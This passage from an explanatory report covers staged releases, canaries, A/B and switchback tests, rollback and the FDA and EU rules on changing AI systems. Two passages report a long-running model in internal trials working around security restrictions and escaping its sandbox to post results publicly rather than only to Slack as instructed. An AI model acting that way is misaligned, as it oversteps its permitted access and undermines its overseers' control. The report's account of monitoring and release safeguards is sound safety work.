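Approval should therefore also cover who gets the change at each stage, which results allow it to spread, which results stop it, and who may stop it. For the proposal to give everyone with a late order a voucher, the plan might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Stage | Who gets the new rule | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 2 days | Staff playing customers | Every voucher reaches the right account | Any payment goes wrong |
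| First customers, 2 days | 1% of customers who complain | Staff find no faults in the records | Anyone gets two vouchers for one order |
| Randomised comparison, 14 days plus a 7-day wait | 5%, chosen at random | More complaints are resolved and the guardrail holds | Repeat complaints clearly rise, or vouchers cost over €4,000 |
| Wider release, 4 weeks | 25%, then everybody | Costs stay close to the forecast | The total number of complaints rises by over 5% |

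The wait is necessary because the guardrail counts repeat complaints within seven days, so the last customers in the trial have until day 21 to complain again. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, describe software for maintaining deployed models that handles such delays by checking incoming data immediately and calculating measures that depend on outcomes later. In the voucher trial, staff can spot a double payment within minutes but must wait a week to count repeat complaints.

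The exact wording of a limit also affects which changes pass. Suppose 10% of customers complain again under the current rule. With about 700 complaints in the trial, the standard error of the change is about 1.2 points. If staff stop only when the measured rise exceeds 3 points, a change that truly causes a 3-point rise passes half the time. If they widen the release only when the 95% interval excludes a 3-point rise, that change passes about one time in 40, but a harmless change fails about one time in four. The approver should choose between these rules before the trial, while nobody knows which one favours the change.

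Many people should be able to halt a release, but only a few should be able to restart it, because an unnecessary halt usually does little harm. Software can also halt a release. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of Meta's release systems return to the previous version when a check fails, while some pause and alert the engineer on duty. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a method for gradually changing the inputs to a production model that also limits in advance how far, how fast and for how long a change may proceed.

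### From staff to a random sample of users

Internal use can expose faults that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model worked around security restrictions in ways the company's release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, added a monitor that follows a whole session, and then restored limited access. The company reports that the monitor caught "considerably more" unwanted actions in replays of the incidents, but gives no figures.

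For this to work, staff have to use the same version as customers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using different builds from customers before the Claude Code faults. The company has said it will add gradual rollouts and soak periods, which are fixed waits before a release goes to more users.

Some operators hand-pick the first outside users. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave full access to GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities to a small group responsible for critical infrastructure, and planned to widen access once it was confident in the results. Such a group may find serious faults quickly, but its experience is a poor guide to how ordinary users will fare.

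A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version first. Spotify explains in its product glossary that a 1% canary can reveal a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle effect. KL and colleagues let service owners skip checks on the smallest groups for the same reason. Any check that does run should compare the new version with the old one over the same hours. Google's Canary Analysis Service, described in ACM Queue (2018), tests only whether the new version is meaningfully worse than a control group. If satisfaction drops every Friday evening, it drops in both groups, so the check raises no alarm.

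The randomised comparison, or A/B test, then measures the effect. It can be wasteful when two versions mostly act alike. Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde (2026), in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation*, point out that subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a noisy difference even when the two policies are identical. They use the propensities to remove some of that noise without changing how the test runs. They also caution that off-policy estimates can't generally replace a live test.

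Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, change the test as well. For a candidate $\pi$ and a current policy $\pi_0$, they choose actions with probability

$$q^*(a \mid x) \propto \big|\pi(a \mid x)-\pi_0(a \mid x)\big|\,\sqrt{s(x,a)},$$

where $s(x,a)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. Suppose both policies show film A 60% of the time, and they show films B and C 30% and 10% of the time in one case and 10% and 30% in the other. An ordinary test spends 60% of its traffic on film A, which reveals nothing about the difference. If the outcomes are equally unpredictable, this design shows only B and C, half the time each. In simulations, the best version of the method matched an ordinary test's accuracy with 39% to 51% of the traffic. But users in such a test never experience the candidate as a whole, so it would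 miss effects that build up over several decisions.

### What a small release can detect

Suppose a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. The formula for rare faults in a simulation applies here too, so 10,000 conversations have a $1-0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$ chance of containing at least one case. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the operator needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999} \approx 30{,}000$$

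conversations. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ conversations show no case, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$. The table applies this to one week of a system that has 10,000 conversations a day and succeeds in about 68% of them:

| Share on the new version | Conversations in a week | Rarest harm with a 95% chance of appearing | 95% margin on the change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 1 in 230 | ±3.5 points |
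| 5% | 3,500 | 1 in 1,200 | ±1.6 points |
| 20% | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 | ±0.9 points |
| 50% | 35,000 | 1 in 11,700 | ±0.7 points |

These figures assume that somebody recognises the harm when it happens. If monitoring catches only half the cases, staff need 60,000 conversations instead of 30,000. If the old version also causes the harm, staff have to detect a change in how often it happens. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases per 10,000, they need about 235,000 conversations with each version.

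Releasing a change to a small share of conversations limits the damage while staff react, which matters most for common faults. Suppose a system handles 10,000 conversations a day and staff need a day to respond. If the change makes 5% of conversations go wrong, a 1% release causes five failures and a full release causes 500. A smaller share doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before a rare fault first appears. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 will occur three times on average in 30,000 conversations with the change, which take 300 days to collect at a 1% share and six days at 50%. For rare but severe harms, the operator has to rely more on targeted tests and hard limits, such as a cap on refunds.

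### Harms that are slow or popular

KL and colleagues distinguish loud faults, such as crashes, from slow ones that appear only after hours of traffic. Changes in people's habits can take months. Customers may gradually learn that complaining earns a voucher, and pupils who get easier exercises may not do worse until the summer exam. A two-week trial would show neither effect, however many people took part.

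Some harmful changes improve the measures that staff are watching. Users in OpenAI's live comparison seemed to like the flattering GPT-4o update, so a larger trial with the same ratings would have made staff more confident in the wrong conclusion. The plan needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on users' immediate approval, such as a later test of what pupils remember or a review of conversations by someone outside the team.

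To catch slow harms, an operator can keep a small random group, perhaps 2% of customers, on the old version for six months after releasing the change to everyone else. Staff must keep each customer on one version, because a person who gets a voucher one week and an apology the next can't show what customers learn from either rule. The drawback is that this group waits six months for a good change. If the old version proves unsafe, the comparison has to end early.

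### Alternating versions over time

Small trials also fail when users compete for a limited resource. In the handoff example, with its 400 difficult cases a day, a 5% trial would never have filled the support team's queue. A switchback test instead puts all users on the same version during each block of time and switches between versions across blocks. The queue then forms whenever the candidate is in use.

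Staff should choose the version for each time block at random. If they alternated every four hours, the candidate version would run during the same hours every day, and busy periods would distort the result. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists daily and weekly cycles among the factors that affect these tests, along with other changes made at the same time.

The main difficulty is carryover, because a queue that builds up under one version is still there when the next one starts. The handoff candidate resolves 71.25% of difficult cases and the current policy 75%, a true difference of −3.75 points. If the first hour after each switch still reflects the previous version, a test with random four-hour blocks would show a difference of only about −2.8 points. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) recommends discarding the data just after each switch, called a burn-in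 period. Discarding one hour would remove about an eighth of the data here and restore the true figure. Without a burn-in, the error in the paper's model falls no faster than $1/\sqrt[3]{T}$ over $T$ periods, so halving it takes at least eight times as long.

Staff also need to know how long the carryover lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a way to estimate this from the data. But *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) warns that carryover is generally hard to understand, and that a long test depends on the market hardly changing while it runs. The results are also less precise, because two weeks of four-hour blocks provide only 84 units to compare, even though about 5,600 difficult cases pass through them. Switchbacks therefore suit queues and prices, which react within hours, but are a poor way to study habits.

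### False alarms from frequent checks

Suppose staff compare the two versions every day for ten days and act on the first result with $p < 0.05$. If the versions are equally good, each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 19%. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that this chance approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which respondents chose at random and an analyst checked for an effect after every ten people. Ordinary tests produced false positives far more often than their nominal rate of 5%.

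If staff know how many times they will look, they can set a stricter threshold. With ten evenly spaced checks, requiring $p$ below about 0.01 each time brings the overall rate back to 5%. If they want to look whenever they like, they can use the "always valid" $p$-values that Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, developed with a colleague, or the matching intervals. Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform*, describe an Adobe service built on such intervals. One common form, for an average of $n$ outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, is

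$$\pm\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\,\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate and staff choose $\rho$ in advance to make the interval narrowest at a particular sample size. Even there, the 95% interval is about 55% wider than an ordinary one. Ten planned checks widen it by only about 30%, so staff who can keep to a schedule get an answer sooner.

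A stricter threshold also delays real alarms. For a serious harm, an operator may reasonably accept more false alarms and keep the strict test for the decision to widen the release. But engineers stop investigating checks that keep failing for no reason. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, a canary is useful if it catches bad releases with high confidence and lets good ones through. Over one year, KL and colleagues cut the false-positive rate of Meta's checks from 12.1% to 2.7%. They caution against lowering the rate simply by loosening checks, since a check that never fails can't catch a bad release.

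### Rolling back

A rollback has to restore everything that changed together. If a release edits the prompt and reorganises the help articles, the old prompt may not work with the reorganised articles. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore treats the whole configuration, including data definitions and search indexes, as the unit of rollback. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each record list the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy in use. Staff can also use this list to find the customers who encountered the faulty version.

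A full rollback can bring back old problems. If the company lowered its refund limit from €50 to €30 after releasing the previous version, the rollback could restore the €50 limit. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) therefore defines rollback as restoring the earlier version and then checking again that it complies with the current rules.

The rollback software needs its own tests, because it may have to run when other parts have failed. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a paper on releasing software to robots, deliberately crashed the component that supplies the measurements during a canary release trial. All 50 runs returned to the old version when a safeguard for such errors was in place, but without it the new version stayed active in all 50, even though the trial had ended.

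The cause of a rollback should determine what happens next. In Sadeghian and colleagues' system, a rollback caused by corrupted input data blocks retraining until the data recover or a time limit expires. After a rollback caused by poor performance, the system can retrain sooner if the situation is severe enough.

They also found that a trial stage can do more harm than good. They scored each approach on 13 data streams by counting correct predictions and subtracting penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When one retraining lowered the score as much as one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and rollback with it, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams. A trial delays good updates as well as bad ones. The score also counts all errors equally, which may suit an operator that ranks advertisements but not one that issues refunds.

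### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old version doesn't undo messages already sent or payments already made. If the voucher rule applied to all 1,000 complaints a day for eight days before staff withdrew it, the company would have paid out about €24,800 in extra vouchers, compared with €1,240 if it applied to only 5% of complaints. Customers who had come to expect a voucher might also be less satisfied with an apology than they were before the change.

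Information can't be withdrawn once others have seen it, either. During OpenAI's internal trial, the long-running model had instructions to post its model-training contest results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it found a weakness in its sandbox and submitted the results to a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cite it.

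A release also changes what the logs record. Once every customer gets a voucher, the operator collects no new evidence about apologies and can't use recent records to evaluate a return to them. Continuing to give a random 5% of customers an apology instead would preserve that evidence. After a rollback, staff should mark the records from the faulty period so that nobody trains the next version on them. The plan should also name someone to correct payments and contact the people affected, since restoring the software does neither.

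### Tickets linked to evidence

Someone who has to decide quickly whether to roll back needs to know why the current version exists and which version is safe to restore. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps this information for teams that train robots. It links each trial run to the decision to use it for training, each frozen set of training data to the policy it produced, and each policy to its test results. Software agents then write a ticket that recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data.

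The ticket lists the supporting evidence, the risks that block a release, the version to restore if necessary, and the approvals required. From this, a team can tell whether a release is on hold because of too little test coverage, which calls for more tests, or because the new policy fails at something its predecessor could do, which calls for a new candidate. The ticket is only advice, and an operator has to confirm any release or rollback.

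The evidence for keeping such a history is promising but narrow. In two robot tasks, the system used test failures to suggest what data to collect next. Final success rates were 83.3% and 78.9% when it had access to records from earlier rounds, and 70.0% and 66.7% when it did not. Each figure comes from three runs of 60 trials. The experiments did not isolate the effect of the tickets, so it is unknown whether the tickets improve release decisions.

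### Keeping score of forecasts

For a support agent, the ticket should also hold the projected effect and, later, the measured one. An invented record of five releases might look like this, in percentage points:

| Change | Projected gain (95% interval) | Live gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund wording | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.5) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Search settings | 4.0 (2.0 to 6.0) | 1.0 | 3.0 |
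| Handoff rule | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.0) | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Shorter prompt | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Clarifying questions | 5.0 (3.0 to 7.0) | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The projections were 2 points too high on average, and three of the five live results fell outside their intervals. If the intervals were sound and the live results exact, that many misses would happen in only about one in 860 sets of five. Noise in the live results explains some of the misses, but approvers still have good reason to treat the next interval as too narrow.

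They can also use the record to correct the next forecast. Subtracting the average overestimate from the voucher projection of 6.2 points leaves 4.2. The past errors have a standard deviation of 1.43 points, so a 95% range for the live result is

$$4.2 \pm 2.78 \times 1.43 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 4.2 \pm 4.3,$$

where 2.78 is the multiplier for a sample of five. The range runs from about zero to 8.5 points. It is wide because five releases are few, and it applies only if the voucher rule resembles the earlier changes.

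The comparison is fair only if staff measure the same outcome the same way both times, as OpenAI did when it ran the same graders before and after its releases. They must also record each forecast before the release and keep the entry even if they roll the change back. Meta's engineers keep a similar record for their release checks. A daily process matches each verdict with what happened afterwards, such as whether someone tried the same change again after a rollback. Two senior engineers also examined 500 failed checks by hand to confirm the results. When an owner wants to alter a check, the software shows how the new version would have performed over the past 30 days, including on known incidents.

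## What do laws and regulators require?

The main US and EU laws contain no general requirement that a person approve each change to an adaptive system. Their requirements depend on what the system does and how many people use it. An operator that complies with consumer and data-protection law can usually change a small film service's recommender, or an agent that issues refunds, without asking any authority. Medical device makers need permission for significant changes, and the EU has special rules for high-risk AI and very large online platforms.

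### Advance permission for changes to medical devices

In the United States, a maker must generally apply to the FDA before it changes a medical device in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model every two months could need six applications a year. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA authorises a set of future changes together with the device, so the maker doesn't have to apply for each one. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, although the FDA had already accepted them for some time, as Al-Faruque (2026) notes in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

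The FDA's guidance on plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes three parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates may happen, and whether software or a person applies them |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each change and release it, with pass marks set in advance |
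| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, and how the tests control the risks |

The impact assessment resembles a projected-impact report, but the maker writes it before the changed version exists, so it can't include that version's test results. The maker gets those later by running the tests in the protocol. The FDA therefore approves a method for judging changes, and the maker applies it.

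The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. It is final but not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law. If a maker departs from an authorised plan, however, the device will generally be "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seek to seize it or obtain a court order. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August version also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

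The 2024 text lists three kinds of change that may suit a plan: retraining the model on new data to improve its accuracy, extending it to new sources of input, and adapting it to a particular group of patients within the population it already serves. The device must keep its intended use. For example, a maker of software that analyses photographs of skin lesions could add support for new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications. The maker would need a new application to add a thermal camera that the plan doesn't mention, or to offer patients a version designed for doctors.

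### How a plan works in practice

That example, like all the others in the guidance, is hypothetical. In another, an AI model monitors a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without a new application. If the model also turns out to predict emergencies before they begin, the maker must apply before claiming that ability, because the plan included no way to test it.

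The size of the test affects which versions pass. Suppose the original model detects 92% of emergencies, the margin is 2 points, and the new version detects 91.5%. With 1,000 emergencies in the test, the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is

$$0.915 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.915 \times 0.085}{1000}} \approx 0.9005,$$

which is just above the 90% limit. With 500 emergencies it is about 0.894, and the same version fails. These figures are invented and treat the original's 92% as exact.

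The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, because small losses can add up. Suppose an update fails if it lowers sensitivity by more than 2 points. Four updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass when compared only with the version before, even though they lower it by 6 points in total. Compared with the original, the second update would fail because it is 3 points worse.

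A maker must also keep its test data separate from its training data. If a version fails, the protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as, presumably, a corrupted data file. This exception is reasonable but open to abuse, because each repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass.

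Following the plan means following its methods too. In an example about ventilator settings, the maker retrains its software for a group of patients named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one it had promised. The maker needs a new application, even though the plan listed the change.

Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, is an early example. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI devices mentions that the maker had included a plan for future changes. The action plan does not give the thresholds those changes had to meet, so readers can't tell from it how demanding the thresholds were.

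US quality rules still require makers to review and approve design changes and keep a record. But the FDA will consider plans in which software applies updates automatically within set limits, so a person need not approve every update immediately before release. When the maker next applies to the FDA for another reason, it must summarise the changes made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

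### Guidance since August 2025

In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document uses the same three parts and applies them to all medical software, whether or not it contains AI. It doesn't create legal requirements, and some countries may not accept such plans.

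*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, from the US FDA's device centre, lists two related documents due in final form, one on change plans for medical devices generally and one on managing AI devices throughout their life. The first was still a draft in early September 2026, according to the insurer Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

Devices built on generative AI, such as language models, raise harder questions. The FDA invited comments until 19 October 2026 on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that such devices can change through changes to their model, prompts, safety limits or user interface, and may respond differently to similar inputs. The FDA suggests first testing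 a device's clinical knowledge and safety, then confirming its performance under realistic conditions. The second step could use past patient records, shadow mode or a study of new patients, depending on the device.

The paper imposes no new duties. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that an FDA official has said formal guidance is the goal. MedTech Dive says that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. Regulators therefore have little experience to help them judge whether a change plan can contain the effects of editing a language model's prompt.

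### Planned and unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI that evaluates what students have learned, including when the results steer their learning. A trained model that uses pupils' answers to choose their next exercise in school could be high-risk. A hand-written rule such as "move up after three correct answers" may not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. The list of high-risk uses does not mention film recommendations or refunds.

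The EU has postponed the duties for these listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety law from August 2027 to August 2028. Most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, so a large update could bring an old system under the Act.

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider (the company that develops it or markets it under its own name) must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements. The provider does this itself for education and credit systems, but some other systems need an outside body to do it.

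A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) adds that changes to systems that keep learning in service are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The definition also excludes planned changes to systems that do not change between releases.

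This resembles the FDA's plan, except that a provider of educational AI can write its own list of future changes and assess it without a regulator's approval. That is faster, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the limits are strict enough. A school that substantially modifies a high-risk AI tutor it has bought takes on the provider's duties, including the assessment.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. Suppose a tutor wrongly rates a group of pupils as weak and gives them only easy exercises. It then collects no evidence that they could solve harder ones, and the next version may repeat the mistake. It is less clear whether the article covers a system that stays frozen in use and learns only when staff retrain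 it offline, although its logs can create the same loop.

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight mainly concern systems in use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. But it doesn't require a named person to approve each new version. The closest duty is in Article 17, which requires providers to have written procedures for managing modifications and a clear division of responsibility among their staff.

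High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and users must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications. The Act does not require them to include propensities, so a compliant log can still be of little use for estimating what another policy would have done. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after release and check that the system still complies.

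### TikTok Lite and the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies stricter rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks every year, including risks to children, public health and elections. They must also assess the risks before introducing functions "likely to have a critical impact" on them, but they do not have to wait for a regulator's approval. Each assessment must consider how the company's recommender systems contribute to the risks, and the company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

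TikTok Lite shows how this duty works. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, asked TikTok for the risk assessment and did not receive it on time.

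On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. It suspected that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks, especially addiction among children, and threatened to order TikTok to suspend it. TikTok suspended the programme two days later. In August it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around this promise. The Commission made these promises legally binding and closed the case.

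The Commission acted within weeks, but only after people had begun to use the programme. The case ended without a decision on whether TikTok had broken the law, so it did not settle what counts as a critical impact. A scheme that pays people to watch more videos is obviously a new function, but a platform might argue that a retrained ranking model is only an update, even though it could increase viewing just as much without visibly changing the app. Operators of large recommenders would be wise to judge a change by its likely effect on users rather than by whether it adds a feature.

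### Limits on reusing logged conversations

Logs of customer conversations usually contain personal data, so in the EU the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits their use. A company that stores a conversation to deal with a complaint still needs a legal basis to train its next support agent on it, such as the customer's consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's rights do not outweigh.

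If the company collected the conversation for another reason and has no consent for the new use, it must usually check that the two uses are compatible. Customers might expect staff to read a few complaints to correct a refund rule, but they are less likely to expect the company to train a general-purpose model on their medical details. The relevant factors under Article 6(4) include the original context, the sensitivity of the data, the possible effects on customers and any safeguards.

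The company must also use no more personal data than it needs and delete the data when the purpose no longer justifies keeping it. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the records remain personal data if someone can link them back to customers. If an outside company inspects conversations on the operator's behalf, a contract must require that company to act only on the operator's instructions.

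These rules affect the estimates as well as privacy. Suppose the six calm customers in the voucher log who received a voucher and remained dissatisfied ask the company to erase their records. The projected success rate then rises from 74% to

$$\frac{200+540}{400+540} \approx 79\%,$$

although vouchers work no better than before. Dissatisfied customers may well be the most likely to make such a request. The operator can reduce this problem by calculating the totals for each group before it deletes the conversations, provided the groups are large enough that the totals don't identify anyone. Staff would lose the ability to replay the deleted conversations, but they could still correct the estimate.

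### Who approves a change, and who checks the forecast

| Rules | Who decides to release a change | What a regulator approves first |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, without a plan | The maker, after FDA authorisation | Each significant change |
| FDA, with a plan | The maker, within the plan's limits | The planned changes and the tests for them |
| EU AI Act, education and credit | The provider | Nothing |
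| Digital Services Act | The platform | Nothing, although the platform must assess major risks first |
| GDPR | The operator | Usually nothing, but it must consult the authority if a high risk remains after safeguards |
| No special rules | Anyone the operator chooses | Nothing |

None of these rules requires an operator to compare its past forecasts with what happened and report how accurate they were. The FDA's approach comes closest, because each new version must pass tests with limits set in advance. But those tests take place before release, and a version can pass them even if the maker's forecast was wrong. For example, if a maker projects 30% fewer false alarms but the plan requires only a statistically significant reduction, a version that achieves a 5% reduction in a large enough test would pass.

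The IMDRF document suggests that a plan may state the software's current performance and its expected performance after the changes. A regulator could compare those expectations with later monitoring data and ask makers with a poor record for stronger evidence. The monitoring required by the EU would produce some of the same data, but its purpose is to show that a system still complies. The Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to have an independent audit every year. The audit could check whether past risk assessments were accurate, but the Act sets no standard of accuracy for them.

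A rule that required operators to compare their forecasts with outcomes would expose habitual optimism, which requiring another signature would not. But operators might make vague forecasts to avoid being wrong, so the rule would have to specify the measure, date and interval in advance.

### Do these rules delay safety fixes?

Critics argue that advance review keeps improvements from people who need them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. Regulators partly agree, and the IMDRF says that traditional review can hold up important updates.

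Delay does the most harm when the device in service has a fault. Suppose a fault harms 2 in every 1,000 patients and the device serves 500 patients a day. If the maker has to wait 90 days for permission to correct the fault, it harms 90 people in the meantime. If an authorised plan already covers the correction and testing takes 10 days, it harms 10. Such plans are regulators' main answer to the criticism.

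A predetermined change control plan works well for faults that the maker can foresee, such as a decline in accuracy when hospitals buy new scanners. It helps less with unexpected faults, because the plan is unlikely to list the correction. Writing and reviewing the plan also adds work at the start for the maker and the FDA. If they can't resolve problems with the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without it, and later changes will need separate applications.

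Makers can prepare for unexpected faults by planning how to stop or reverse a change. The FDA's guidance suggests that they consider when they would return devices to an earlier version. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. Disabling a faulty function is often quicker and safer than rushing out a new model, but it can harm patients who depend on that function.

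The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before generative AI devices are released if they are monitored more closely afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would bring useful devices and corrections to patients sooner. But monitoring can take a long time to reveal a rare harm, so this approach is reasonable for common, reversible errors and much harder to justify for rare errors that could kill a patient.
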